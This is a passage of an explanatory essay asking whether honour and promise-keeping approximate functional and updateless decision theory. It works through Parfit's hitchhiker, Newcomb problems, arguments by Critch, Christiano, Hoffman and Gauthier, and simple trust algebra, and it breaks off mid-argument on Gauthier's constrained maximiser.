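# Honour and promise-keeping as guides to rational choice

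## What is the claim, and what does one need to know to judge it?

Most people feel that they ought to keep a promise even after they have got what they wanted from it, and even when nobody would notice if they broke it. Honour, in the narrow sense, is this felt obligation to keep one's word regardless of present advantage. (In a wider sense it also includes avenging insults.) Decision theory, which studies how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose, has long had difficulty accounting for this feeling. Under its standard theory, a selfish agent should break a promise as soon as keeping it is no longer to the agent's advantage. Yet when other people can tell that agents reason this way, those agents miss bargains that honourable people get.

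Some decision theorists conclude that the sense of honour approximates what correct reasoning recommends to anyone whose conduct other people can predict. Others think it only shows what people value, or that it is an evolved shortcut that misleads in unusual cases. Both sides argue from the same story about a man in a desert.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The story first appears in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver around and offers her a great reward, payable when they reach his home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying": he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. He cannot hide this from the driver, so he spends the night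 in the desert.

Later writers raised the stakes and added numbers. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the traveller is dying, and death would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The fare is $1,000, which the traveller would withdraw from a cash machine in town. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A web article, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, casts the psychologist Paul Ekman as the driver because of his life's work on facial micro-expressions, and has him ask questions such as "Have you really thought through what you'll do?" The story requires only a predictor, meaning anyone who forms a better-than-chance belief about what an agent will do and acts on it, such as a landlord assessing a tenant.

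The puzzle concerns a traveller for whom paying in town is a net loss of $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for everything the agent cares about, so if the traveller would hate to break a promise, that figure should already include the dislike. The web article grants in a footnote that a decent person would just pay, and asks instead what would happen to an ideally selfish agent.

### Why one theory refuses and two others pay

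Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best causal effects from now on. As Topper (2020) explains in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, a CDT agent weighs an act by imagining the world exactly as it is, except for the act and its effects. Once such an agent is in town at the cash machine, nothing she does can send her back to the desert. She will be alive whether or not she pays, but paying would leave her $1,000 poorer, so she refuses.

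In the desert, she can foresee that she will reason this way. So when the driver asks whether she will pay, "yes" is a lie, and 99 times in 100 the driver detects it and leaves without her.

Parfit argues that she cannot simply decide, in the desert, to keep her word. The decision would be good for her, but nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. If she can decide to pay, she must already believe that she will not always act in her own interest. A device that forced her to pay would solve the problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would do better with one, but she has no such device in the desert.

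Functional decision theory (FDT) holds that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, though neither display causes the other. The driver's forecast is related to the traveller's decision in roughly this way. Once in town, an FDT traveller therefore asks what would be true if her reasoning led her to refuse to pay. The driver, anticipating the same reasoning, would almost certainly have foreseen the refusal, and the traveller would be dead, so she pays.

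The formulas show where the two theories part. Leaving out the symbols for the agent's background beliefs, each theory picks the act $a$ that maximises one of these:

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{ACT}=a),\ \text{OBS}=x\big)$$

$$\text{FDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(x)=a)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the outcome, $\mathbb{E}$ is its expectation, $x$ is what the agent has observed, and $do$ means "set this by hand and recompute only what depends on it". A CDT agent treats "I am in town" as a settled fact, so she counts the rescue as certain whichever act she considers. An FDT agent uses the same observation only to pick out which of her outputs she is setting, namely the one for the situation of being in town. The rescue depends on that output, so it varies with her choice. If death counts as zero, and the driver is as good at recognising a true "yes"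 as a false one, the sums come out like this:

| What the traveller would do in town | Chance of rescue | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 |
| Refuse | 1% | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |

It seems strange for a person standing safely in town to work out her chances of having got there. This reasoning is also the least finished part of FDT. The method requires working out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an answer that it does not in fact give, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. They call discovering what depends on a decision procedure's output perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The dependence is stipulated in the hitchhiker story, but somebody would have to argue for it in the case of a real driver.

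Updateless decision theory (UDT) gives the same verdict more directly. A policy specifies what an agent would do in each situation it might face, including situations that never arise. Under UDT, one should follow the policy that looked best before one's observations, even after making them. For a UDT traveller, the table above is the whole calculation. She could have done it before setting out, and arriving in town gives her no reason to redo it. The idea goes back to Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, a follow-up in February 2010 made the theory rank whole policies instead of single acts. Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version of FDT also ranks policies.

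So the two theories agree about the hitchhiker. We can call the reasoning they share "policy reasoning", which means choosing the act that belongs to the best policy, as judged before the agent knew the facts of the case.

### The same sums without a promise

Yudkowsky and Soares pair the hitchhiker problem with the transparent Newcomb problem, which they credit to the philosopher Gary Drescher. An agent faces two see-through boxes, one of which holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full. Should the agent take the contents of both?

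A CDT agent takes both boxes, since the money is already there. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares call this choice "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, and the payoffs do match, since in both cases a prize worth $1,000,000 goes to those whom the predictor expects to give up $1,000 afterwards. But they also report that the common view is that a rational agent takes both boxes, while many people's intuition favours paying the driver. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes, but grants that people who leave the $1,000 nearly always end up richer.

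Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains the split. The stories make different things vivid, cash in a box in one and death in the desert in the other. The hitchhiker case also has "moral overtones", because a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording deserve little trust. This may dismiss the intuitions too quickly. Nobody has promised the predictor anything, so if people are moved by the promise, they are responding to a real difference between the stories, even though it doesn't appear in the payoffs. Either explanation is a problem for anyone hoping to use honour as a guide to rational choice.

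### The claim itself

The claim is that an ordinary person who says "I gave my word" and pays the driver reaches the same conclusion as someone using policy reasoning, without doing that reasoning.

*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to stating the claim in full. In its version of the story, the predictor is perfect, the fare is one cent, and the travellers who get rescued are those who will pay even though they know that paying will bring them nothing. The essay argues that human ancestors passed through many such filters, which left us with a disposition that feels like "something we should do". It draws on Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which holds that moral inclinations, like the pull towards leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, respond to links between act and goal that are real but not causal. Drescher speculates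 that natural selection favoured minds that act on such links because doing so is correct. The essay adds thought experiments but no data. Its argument also covers more than honour, including parents' care for their children and loyalty between accomplices, and the traveller in its one-cent story never makes a promise.

Others have put the idea more modestly. Critch, in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, argues that whenever someone reasons about you and decides to trust you, you are in a fuzzy version of Newcomb's problem. Critch claims only that betraying them is "sometimes a logical fallacy", even when it wouldn't harm your reputation. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends thinking of this kind of decision theory as cooperation with one's past self, and says that this gives the same advice in practice.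 An honourable person would explain paying the driver in much the same way.

Two weaker claims are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that keeping promises protects your reputation. It does, and *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives this as the standard explanation of human honour: people deal with each other repeatedly, and those known to keep their word get more deals. But future deals are effects of the present act, so a CDT agent already counts them as benefits and needs no new theory to keep her word. The desert story deliberately excludes such effects, so the traveller loses nothing later by breaking her promise. The stronger claim is about what reason she could still have to keep it.

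The other weaker claim is that promises bind morally. Hardly anyone disputes it, though philosophers disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sorts most of the answers by where the duty comes from:

- Conventionalists locate it in promising as a social practice. A promise on this view is a bit like a home run in baseball, which makes no sense outside the game, and a person who breaks one wrongs the practice or the people who keep it up.
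- Expectation theorists locate it in what the promisor has led the other person to expect.
- Normative power theorists think people can bind themselves directly, by saying so. Hume mocked the idea by comparing it to transubstantiation. Its modern defenders ground the power in the interests it serves: for Joseph Raz, people's interest in being able to commit themselves to others; for David Owens, an interest in having authority over what somebody else does. Owens's own example happens to be a promised lift home.

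(The encyclopedia also lists a family of views that base the duty on joint commitment.) On any of these accounts, the traveller may owe the driver $1,000. None of them includes the claim that paying is good for the traveller, or that a selfish agent who refuses has made an error of reasoning. Hobbes's account comes closest to appealing to self-interest. On the encyclopedia's reading, he thinks it is rational to keep promises only for fear of punishment, but punishment is again an effect of the act, and the driver cannot punish anyone.

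### What it would take for honour to be a proxy

A pupil who has memorised the times table can say that 7 × 8 is 56 without multiplying, but she may be unable to answer 17 × 23. The claim that "honour approximates policy reasoning" could mean only that honour, like the pupil, gives correct answers in familiar cases without doing the reasoning, or it could mean a good deal more.

At the least, the claim could mean that honour leads people to the right act, so that those who feel bound by ordinary promises do what they would have chosen by policy reasoning. The hitchhiker who pays is one example. How often this happens depends on how well real people read each other and how much is at stake.

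The claim could also mean that honour gives the right act for the right reason. Under policy reasoning, the hitchhiker should pay because the rescue depended on the driver's forecast. If the driver couldn't read faces and picked up everyone who said yes, a selfish policy reasoner would keep the money, and a feeling that tracked her reason should weaken too. A commenter under the LessWrong essay gives grounds for doubting that honour tracks this reason. On his account, natural selection didn't change people's decision theory, but made them poor liars and gave them an "honor" module, a plain dislike of breaking promises. The hitchhiker then pays because breaking the promise would feel worse than losing the fare, a choice that textbook economics can explain. The essay's hitchhiker pays too, so observing the payment cannot settle which account is true.

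On the most ambitious reading, honour gives the right act even in unfamiliar cases, where there is no promise, no face to read and no custom to follow. The transparent boxes are one such case, and counterfactual mugging is a harder one. In counterfactual mugging, a stranger asks for money because he would have paid a reward if a coin had landed the other way.

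## Why might sound reasoning say to keep a promise that no longer pays?

The driver in the desert detects 99% of lies and can save the promiser's life. Most people who accept a promise are much worse at detecting lies and usually have less to offer. Policy reasoning can still favour keeping one's word to them, but only up to a certain loss, which can be calculated with simple algebra.

### What a promise is worth keeping for

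Suppose a woman asks a man for help and promises to do something for him afterwards. She is a keeper if she would carry out the promise once she had the help, and a breaker if she wouldn't. He decides whether to trust her based on his impression of her, and he trusts a keeper with probability $k$ and a breaker with probability $b$. His help is worth $B$ to her, she loses $c$ by keeping the promise, and getting no help is worth zero.

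A keeper pays only if she gets the help, so she can expect $k(B-c)$. A breaker can expect $bB$. Keeping is the better policy when

$$k(B-c) > bB$$

and dividing both sides by $kB$ turns this into

$$\frac{c}{B} < 1-\frac{b}{k}$$

The left side is the share of the benefit that keeping the promise uses up. The right side depends only on how much better keepers do than breakers at winning trust.

A poor judge of character might trust promise-keepers 60% of the time and promise-breakers 50% of the time. A selfish person dealing with him does better on average as a keeper only if the promised payment is less than 1 − 0.5/0.6, or one sixth, of the value of what he offers. For a rescue worth $1,000,000, the limit is about $167,000, so the hitchhiker's $1,000 fare is easily justified. For a favour worth $200, the limit is about $33, so a selfish person who had promised $50 would do better on average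 as a breaker.

The size of the stakes therefore matters a great deal, which discussions of Newcomb's problem tend to obscure by putting $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. A blog post, *Newcomb's Paradox occurs in real life* (2026), considers the version with a closed box and a predictor who is right 51% of the time. People who leave the $1,000 average $510,000, while those who take both boxes average $491,000. But if the closed box might hold only $1,001, the post's author would take both. With prizes that close together, leaving the $1,000 would be the better bet only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time.

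For a man who trusts everybody, $k = b = 1$ and the limit is zero, as it is for a driver who can't read faces. Yet many people would feel more bound to keep a promise to him because he trusted them blindly.

The two probabilities have to describe how the same person would have fared under each policy, so correlation alone isn't enough either. If landlords favour tenants with steady jobs, and those tenants usually pay their rent, then good payers will find flats more easily than bad ones. But a particular tenant with a steady job would have got the flat whatever she meant to do about the rent, so for her $k$ equals $b$.

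Finally, they have to be the probabilities from before she knew whether he would trust her. A CDT agent who already has his help in effect sets both $k$ and $b$ to 1. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, doesn't help here. Schwarz observes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that it recommends taking both boxes when both are transparent, because the agent can already see the million and her choice is no news about it. Someone who wants to justify keeping the promise has to explain why she should go on using the old probabilities, and the algebra doesn't explain that.

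### Critch's weak predictor

Andrew Critch tries to explain it in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* (2017). He starts with the transparent boxes but makes the predictor worse, so that it is perfect 10% of the time and random the other 90%. Critch points out that 10% of $1,000,000 is still far more than $1,000, so one should be the sort of person who leaves the $1,000. The formula gives the same answer. If the random predictions fill the box half the time, then $k$ is 0.55 and $b$ is 0.45, and the policy is worth having even if it means leaving about $182,000 behind.

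He uses this weak predictor as a model for anyone who gives you an opportunity on trust. He says the resulting reason for loyalty is stronger the more valuable the opportunity was ($B$) and the better you think they understood you (the gap between $k$ and $b$). The argument so far relies only on the formula.

But to show that betrayal can be a logical mistake, Critch needs a further claim. He thinks most people who leave the $1,000 haven't found the error in the argument for taking it, and have only turned their attention away from it. He thinks the error is assuming that you are really standing in front of the boxes. If the predictor works by imagining you, you might be the imagined version, which the predictor ran yesterday to decide what to put in the box. Critch puts the chance of this at 50%, relying on a result by Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey that is similar to a 1997 result by Piccione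 and Rubinstein.

If you believed you might be the version of yourself that the predictor imagines, you could leave the $1,000 on purely causal grounds. If you are the imagined version, leaving the money causes the predictor to fill the box for the real you, and if you are the real one, it costs you $1,000. If you care what the real you gets, a chance of about one in a thousand of being imagined is enough to justify leaving the money. So the simulation claim, if true, makes a new decision theory unnecessary here.

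Even if part of your mind knows that it is conscious, and a figure in somebody else's head presumably isn't, the part that makes this decision can't use that fact to work out whether it is in your head or a predictor's. Critch illustrates this with a person whose way of deciding begins "if I'm conscious, do one thing, otherwise do another". An accurate predictor has to work through the first branch, because the real person will follow it. A post called *Notes on "Can you control the past"* adds that the predictor only needs to run the person's decision algorithm, which is much smaller than the whole person.

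This is a reasonable answer if the predictor actually runs your reasoning. A driver who watches for a blush or a landlord who reads references doesn't do that. Both could easily manage $k = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$ without running any reasoning that you could mistake for your own. Some people do judge others by asking "what would I do in her position, if I were like her?", which is closer to what Critch has in mind, but it is hard to believe that this accounts for most trust between people.

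The difference matters for Critch's main practical conclusion. Suppose you have already benefited from someone's trust, you no longer like them, and you expect no damage to your reputation from letting them down. Loyalty then looks like the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of spending more on something because of what you have already spent. Critch replies that the person may still be deciding whether to trust you, and that you may be the imagined version of yourself on which their decision depends. This reply fails without the simulation claim. The remaining argument is that people with a loyal policy get more such opportunities, but a CDT agent accepts this too and still takes the money.

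He even recommends leaving the $1,000 when the large box is empty, which he likens to being trustworthy towards someone who didn't trust you. This advice depends on the predictor in his version looking for a forecast that will come true. If an agent would leave the $1,000 whether the large box was full or empty, the only such forecast is that she will leave it, so the predictor fills the box. In Drescher's version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, so leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box gains her nothing.

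### A proposal of marriage

In *Newcomb's problem happened to me* (2010), Critch had already described what he took to be a real case. A man he calls Joe wants to marry Kate, who will accept only if Joe is certain that he would never try to leave her. Joe thinks he is 90% likely to be happy in the marriage and 10% likely to be miserable, and he values these outcomes at 125 and −125. He expects Kate to say yes with probability 0.8 if he proposes sincerely, but only 0.4 if he is insincere, because she has a 50% chance of seeing through him.

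The marriage is worth 100 to Joe if he can never leave, and the freedom to leave would add 12.5, so in the formula $B$ is 112.5 and $c$ is 12.5. Keeping the promise would use up 11% of the benefit, and the limit is 50%. A sincere Joe can expect 80 and an insincere one 45. (The post gives 40 because it omits the value of being free to leave.) Joe had been a causal decision theorist who expected to leave if he became unhappy. According to the post, he then noticed the resemblance to Newcomb's problem, adopted a moral commitment never to leave Kate, and proposed.

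Several commenters denied that Joe's commitment to Kate was a Newcomb problem, and they had a good test. Causal decision theory (CDT) gives the losing answer in Newcomb's problem. But Joe committed himself before Kate did, so his commitment could causally influence her decision, and a CDT agent who could commit himself would have done the same. A test of policy reasoning would come years later, if Joe is married and miserable and Kate's "yes" is long past.

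Another commenter doubted that Kate could do better than look up the divorce rate for couples like them. If she couldn't, she would have been equally likely to accept a sincere Joe and an insincere one, and by the formula his sincerity gained him nothing. The 50% is Joe's guess about her. People often have to guess at such numbers, and it would take experiments to find out how well people read each other.

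### Christiano's rule

Paul Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, proposes a rule that makes the guessing unnecessary. He judges acts by their results, as consequentialists do, but when he considers an act, he pretends that choosing it makes everyone know that he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he also counts the harm of the other person having known that he would break it. If he is thinking of passing on a secret, he also counts the harm of never having heard it. He has already heard the secret, but he decides as if he didn't yet know whether his friend would tell him.

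If everyone knows what kind of person he is, people always trust a keeper and never a breaker, so the rule sets $k = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the condition becomes $c/B < 1$. He should keep any promise if he would lose less by keeping it than he gained from the other person's trust. The table shows how much stricter this requirement is than the one the formula gives with realistic judges.

| Who is deciding whether to trust | $k$ | $b$ | Highest cost justified by a $1,000,000 rescue | Highest cost justified by a $200 favour |
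|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poor judge of character | 0.60 | 0.50 | $167,000 | $33 |
| Critch's 10% predictor | 0.55 | 0.45 | $182,000 | $36 |
| The driver in the desert | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $198 |
| Anyone, under Christiano's rule | 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $200 |

Christiano suggests making decisions as if his choice could directly influence what people already think of him. He says their opinion actually depends on their past dealings with him, their dealings with people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he might do, and what they read in his face and manner. He argues that these influences must in some sense add up to 100%, and he thinks basically all of them give him a reason to act with integrity, so pretending that his choice is the only influence should lead to roughly the same decisions.

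Christiano's choice today need not control all of his friend's opinion of him, even though the influences on that opinion add up to all of it. His friend's past dealings with him are over. Today's choice will affect the friend's opinion tomorrow, but that is reputation, which a CDT agent already counts. The friend's dealings with similar people matter only to the extent that those people decide as Christiano does. Christiano says that if people read his face and manner without bias, being a certain kind of person will cause them to believe that he is. But a judgement can be unbiased and still uninformative. A driver who knows that half of all travellers pay, and who can tell nothing from faces, will give every traveller a 50% chance of paying. His estimates are unbiased, yet $k$ equals $b$.

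So the list doesn't establish that $k = 1$ and $b = 0$. This matters little when the rescue is valuable enough, since even with Critch's predictor it would justify the hitchhiker's fare many times over, but it is decisive for the $200 favour.

Christiano has another argument, about bad behaviour that will probably go unnoticed. Suppose Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of detecting that Bob has behaved badly. It seems that Bob has a tenth as much to fear in the second case. Christiano thinks her reaction would be about ten times as strong, for several reasons:

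- If Alice wants to deter something she rarely catches, she needs a larger penalty.
- She has about a tenth as many such cases to learn from, so each one counts for more.
- People are especially suspicious of those who cheat when they probably won't get caught, and take it as better evidence of real character.

If Bob loses 100 when caught in the first case and 1,000 in the second, his expected loss is 50 in both. One commenter objected that other people can rarely tell how likely a cheat thought he was to get caught. Even if Christiano is right, Bob's losses reduce $c$, the net cost of behaving well. They don't change $k$ or $b$, or give anyone a reason to decide as if the past depended on the choice.

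Christiano doesn't claim to rely on policy reasoning alone. He says that some of his considerations matter only because he uses UDT. He also admits that if his own interests favoured something close to complete integrity, he would choose complete integrity, because this would help the people around him at little loss to himself. That reason is good, but it is altruistic. He adds that people have emotional responses, including the desire to behave honourably, which "seem designed to implement integrity", and that his rule satisfies them. This is very close to the claim that honour approximates policy reasoning, though he doesn't argue for it.

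He also doesn't apply the rule everywhere. If he and a friend were trying to think of the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't assume that picking 17 made the friend know he would pick it. He calls the rule an approximation and falls back on updateless decision theory (UDT) for unusual cases. In a comment six years later, he still broadly endorsed the post, but he had come to think that his earlier attempts to justify moral norms on consequentialist grounds involved some motivated reasoning.

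Christiano (2013), in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, addresses the same problem with an earlier theory, which judges an act by what would happen if the theory recommended it. Someone who follows the theory reasons that a friend would not have confided in them if the theory recommended betraying confidences, so it recommends keeping them. Christiano argues that the theory can't defeat itself, because any other recommendation would by definition have had worse consequences. But the reasoning about confidences holds only if the friend's trust depends on what the theory recommends. A friend who has never heard of the theory, and who can't detect its influence on the person in front of him, would confide in its followers regardless of what it recommended. The 2016 rule avoids this difficulty because its followers pretend that everyone knows.

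### Hoffman's reply

Pretending that everyone knows creates a difficulty, because not everyone is a friend. Ben Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally* (2017), thinks the rule is on the right track and explains why one should keep one's word, but says it leaves out integrity of character. His example is someone in an occupied country who could hide Anne Frank's family in the attic. This person benefits from getting on with Nazi neighbours, who would be very disappointed to find out. Under the rule, their disappointment seems to count against hiding the family.

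When Hoffman put this to him, Christiano answered that the choice reveals only that the householder would act subversively if he or she were a dissident, so the householder need not imagine telling the neighbours "I am a dissident". Hoffman replied that under such a regime it is dangerous even to be thought of as someone who would do this, because conformist groups punish members who have their own principles, even those who agree with the group. He concludes that anyone following a rule based on what others would think will give in once a violent enough gang demands it.

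Hoffman argues that the neighbours' goodwill should have had no moral weight, or almost none, to begin with. It is therefore not enough that the calculation gives the right answer for a decent householder, who values the family's lives far above that goodwill. The practical worry behind this is that $B$ in the formula is the value of the other side's trust, and a group that can ruin people by withdrawing its trust can make $B$ very large. The group can then declare any act it likes to be a test of loyalty.

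The example counts against using Christiano's rule as a general account of integrity, but not against promise-keeping in the narrow sense, because the householder never promised the neighbours anything. Hoffman would like to separate the parts of a relationship where people want to reveal information from those where they want to conceal it, but this is an intuition he hasn't worked out. He also wants a kind of integrity that doesn't depend on one's surroundings. For example, he would like his friends to be sure that he wouldn't shun them even if everyone else did.

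### Do ordinary dealings resemble Newcomb's problem?

All of this assumes that trust between people is enough like prediction in Newcomb's problem for the comparison to be useful. *Newcomblike problems are the norm* argues that such situations are common in human life. Silas Barta gives the longest list of examples in *Real-world Newcomb-like Problems* (2011), including shoplifting, cheating in tests, voting, lying and the costly punishment of criminals. According to Barta, in each case you can enjoy some larger benefit only if you are willing to accept a harm in certain circumstances. For example, shops would not be so cheap and lightly guarded if you were willing to steal, and tests would not let you show your ability if you were willing to cheat.

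These claims are false as descriptions of an individual's situation. Plenty of pupils cheat and go on sitting tests, and a thief finds the same prices in the shops as everybody else. A commenter under Barta's post made a similar point about fishing. Fishermen often overfish despite the risk that stocks will disappear, and the stocks often do. According to the commenter, it is invigilators and reputation that limit cheating.

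The problem is that $k$ and $b$ in the formula are practically equal, because a shopkeeper sets prices by the amount of theft in the area, which one customer's policy doesn't noticeably change. Barta answers that your decisions are correlated with other people's, so if you would steal, you probably already live in a place with more theft. That would help if a great many customers reasoned so much like you that your choice settled theirs, but Barta doesn't show that they do. A promise made face to face is a better case, because the other person has formed an opinion of you in particular.

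Lending lies somewhere in between. *Newcomb's Paradox occurs in real life* argues that although lenders can sue or damage a borrower's credit record, their main protection is to predict who will repay. Its example is a loan of $1,000 now against $1,200 in a year, and it concludes that a moderately good predictor is enough to make the exchange work. That may be right for the lender, but it isn't for a selfish borrower who faces no penalty for default. With the poor judge's 0.6 and 0.5, repaying is the better policy for that borrower only if having $1,000 now is worth more than $7,200 next year. With a lender who predicts as well as the driver in the desert, the threshold falls to about $1,212.

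Most bargains are more like the loan than the rescue. People usually give up something worth a fair part of what they get, so $c/B$ is not small, and keeping promises is the better policy only if the other party is a very good judge of character. Parfit's hitchhiker makes policy reasoning look stronger than it usually is, because paying $1,000 to save your life is an unusually good bargain.

Some philosophers object, more basically, that Newcomb's problem makes no sense as a decision. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, reports that Richard Jeffrey came to compare such problems to Escher's staircase, and adds that the search for real-life analogues has distracted people from the predictor's role in the original. The agent is supposed to know that the forecast will match whatever she chooses. The worry is that if something guarantees the match regardless of her deliberation, she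 has nothing left to decide, but if her deliberation settles the choice, she can't know beforehand that the forecast will match.

This problem may be serious with a perfect predictor, but it is much less serious with the man who trusts 60% of people who will keep their promises and 50% of those who will break them. For example, a poker player can know that her opponent detects her bluffs slightly better than chance and still have to decide whether to bluff.

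The abstract of *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* claims more modestly that cases in which the rival theories disagree are rare, and that one can often deal with them by changing other parts of the description. Promises partly support this. If we count the guilt, the gossip and the lost friendship, breaking a promise is often a bad idea by the standards of causal decision theory (CDT) too. Even if people constantly judge each other's character, it may seldom matter which theory one follows.

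Someone who could look sincere while planning to break her promise would be trusted as often as someone who planned to keep it, so her $b$ would equal her $k$. Under policy reasoning, she should then break her word whenever keeping it would leave her worse off. An honourable person who could deceive equally well would still feel bound to keep her promise.

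## Is it rational to keep the promise, or only to be the kind of person who would?

A selfish person may do better on average by being someone who keeps promises, but by the time she has to keep one, she usually already has whatever being trusted could gain her. Many philosophers conclude that honour is a good trait for her to have, but that she acts irrationally each time she acts on it. If they are right, honour is closer to a mistake that benefits her than to an approximation of correct reasoning about what to do.

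### The Foole and the sensible knave

The problem is much older than Newcomb's. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who sees nothing unreasonable in breaking a covenant when doing so benefits him. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) quotes the philosopher David Gauthier's summary of the Foole's argument, that a reason for making an agreement is a reason for keeping it only if it affects what one gains by keeping it. On this view, the hitchhiker's wish to get out of the desert gave her a reason to promise payment, but it gives her no reason to pay once she is out.

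Hobbes answers that the Foole can't reasonably expect to profit from breaking his covenant. People who band together for safety would admit a covenant-breaker only by mistake, and he would be unwise to stake his life on their mistakes. This is good advice for anyone whose breach is likely to be discovered.

Hume's "sensible knave", in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), agrees that honesty is generally the best policy and follows it except when a breach would enrich him without shaking anyone's trust. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an argument that satisfied such a man. He appeals mainly to the reader's revulsion and to the peace of mind that knaves give up, and adds that they tend to overreach and get caught. Readers with a sense of honour will accept this reply, but they already believed they should keep their promises.

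Hume also described what happens when two selfish people can foresee each other's conduct. *Rationality and Success* (Greene, 2013) discusses Gauthier's version. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. But once the first farmer has his crops in, helping his neighbour would take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so each harvests alone.

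### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to refute the Foole without appealing to anyone's feelings. He compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself, given what others are doing. A constrained maximiser passes up chances to cheat people she expects to cooperate, provided the arrangement would be nearly fair and optimal if everyone stuck to it. When she expects others to cheat, she behaves exactly like a straightforward maximiser. She also refuses lopsided bargains, because if people knew she would settle for any small gain, they would never offer her more.

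In a long series of dealings, constrained and straightforward maximisers may both cooperate for the sake of later rounds. On the last round, the constrained maximiser still cooperates with a partner she trusts, but the straightforward maximiser doesn't.

Gauthier asks whether it is better to be a straightforward maximiser or a constrained one. If other people treated both alike, the straightforward maximiser would do better, since he could exploit everyone who cooperated with him. But people who recognise him won't cooperate with him. If everyone's character were fully visible, he could never exploit anyone, while the constrained maximiser would benefit from cooperating whenever she met another of her kind.

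Real people's characters are neither fully visible nor fully hidden. Gauthier calls them "translucent", meaning that others can judge them with less than certainty but better than by guesswork. As Esmaeili sets out the argument, each person in a single dealing ends up with one of these values:

- 1 for exploiting a cooperator
- $u''$ for cooperating with a cooperator
- $u'$ when neither cooperates
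- 0 for cooperating with someone who cheats

Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers in the population and $p$ the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let $q$ be the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser who recognises and exploits her.

A constrained maximiser can count on $u'$ to begin with. With probability $rp$ she meets another of her kind and they cooperate, which adds $u''-u'$. With probability $(1-r)q$ she meets a cheat who exploits her, and she loses the $u'$. Her expected value is therefore

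$$u' + rp(u''-u') - (1-r)qu'$$

A straightforward maximiser also starts from $u'$. With probability $rq$ he exploits a cooperator and gains $1-u'$, so he can expect

$$u' + rq(1-u')$$

She does better than he does when $rp(u''-u')$ is greater than $rq(1-u') + (1-r)qu'$. Dividing both sides by $rq(u''-u')$ gives Gauthier's condition:

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)u'}{r(u''-u')}$$

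The fraction $(1-u')/(u''-u')$ compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The other fraction allows for the risk that someone exploits the constrained maximiser, a risk the hitchhiker doesn't run because the driver does her part first. Without that second fraction, the condition would be $c/B < 1-b/k$ in different letters.

Suppose that $u'$ is 1/3, $u''$ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers. Exploiting someone gains 2/3 and cooperating gains 1/3, so the ratio of these gains is 2. The risk of exploitation adds 1, so $p/q$ must exceed 3 for constrained maximisers to do better. If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.2, both kinds of people average exactly 0.4, and any improvement in judgement favours the constrained maximiser. With these payoffs, the required ratio is $1+1/r$, where $r$ is the proportion of constrained maximisers. It is 11 if one person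 in ten is a constrained maximiser and 101 if one in a hundred is, so the rarer constrained maximisers are, the better they must be at judging whom to trust.

Gauthier takes this as a reason to get better at judging whether people are sincere. On his view, if cooperation doesn't benefit someone who can't tell, her irrationality lies in failing to develop that skill.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may cover only one person joining a population of people who simply follow rules. It doesn't show what a group of rational people would choose to be. This matters because, on the numbers above, if $p/q$ is 4, constrained maximisers do better than cheats when more than a third of the others are constrained maximisers, and worse when fewer are. So people in a largely honourable population and people in a population of cheats would each have good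 reason to stay as they are. Similarly, in a single dealing, two constrained maximisers who each expect the other to hold back will both hold back, so both expectations will be correct.

### Making oneself irrational

Even if the condition holds, Gauthier has shown only that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser. To refute the Foole, he also needs the claim that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

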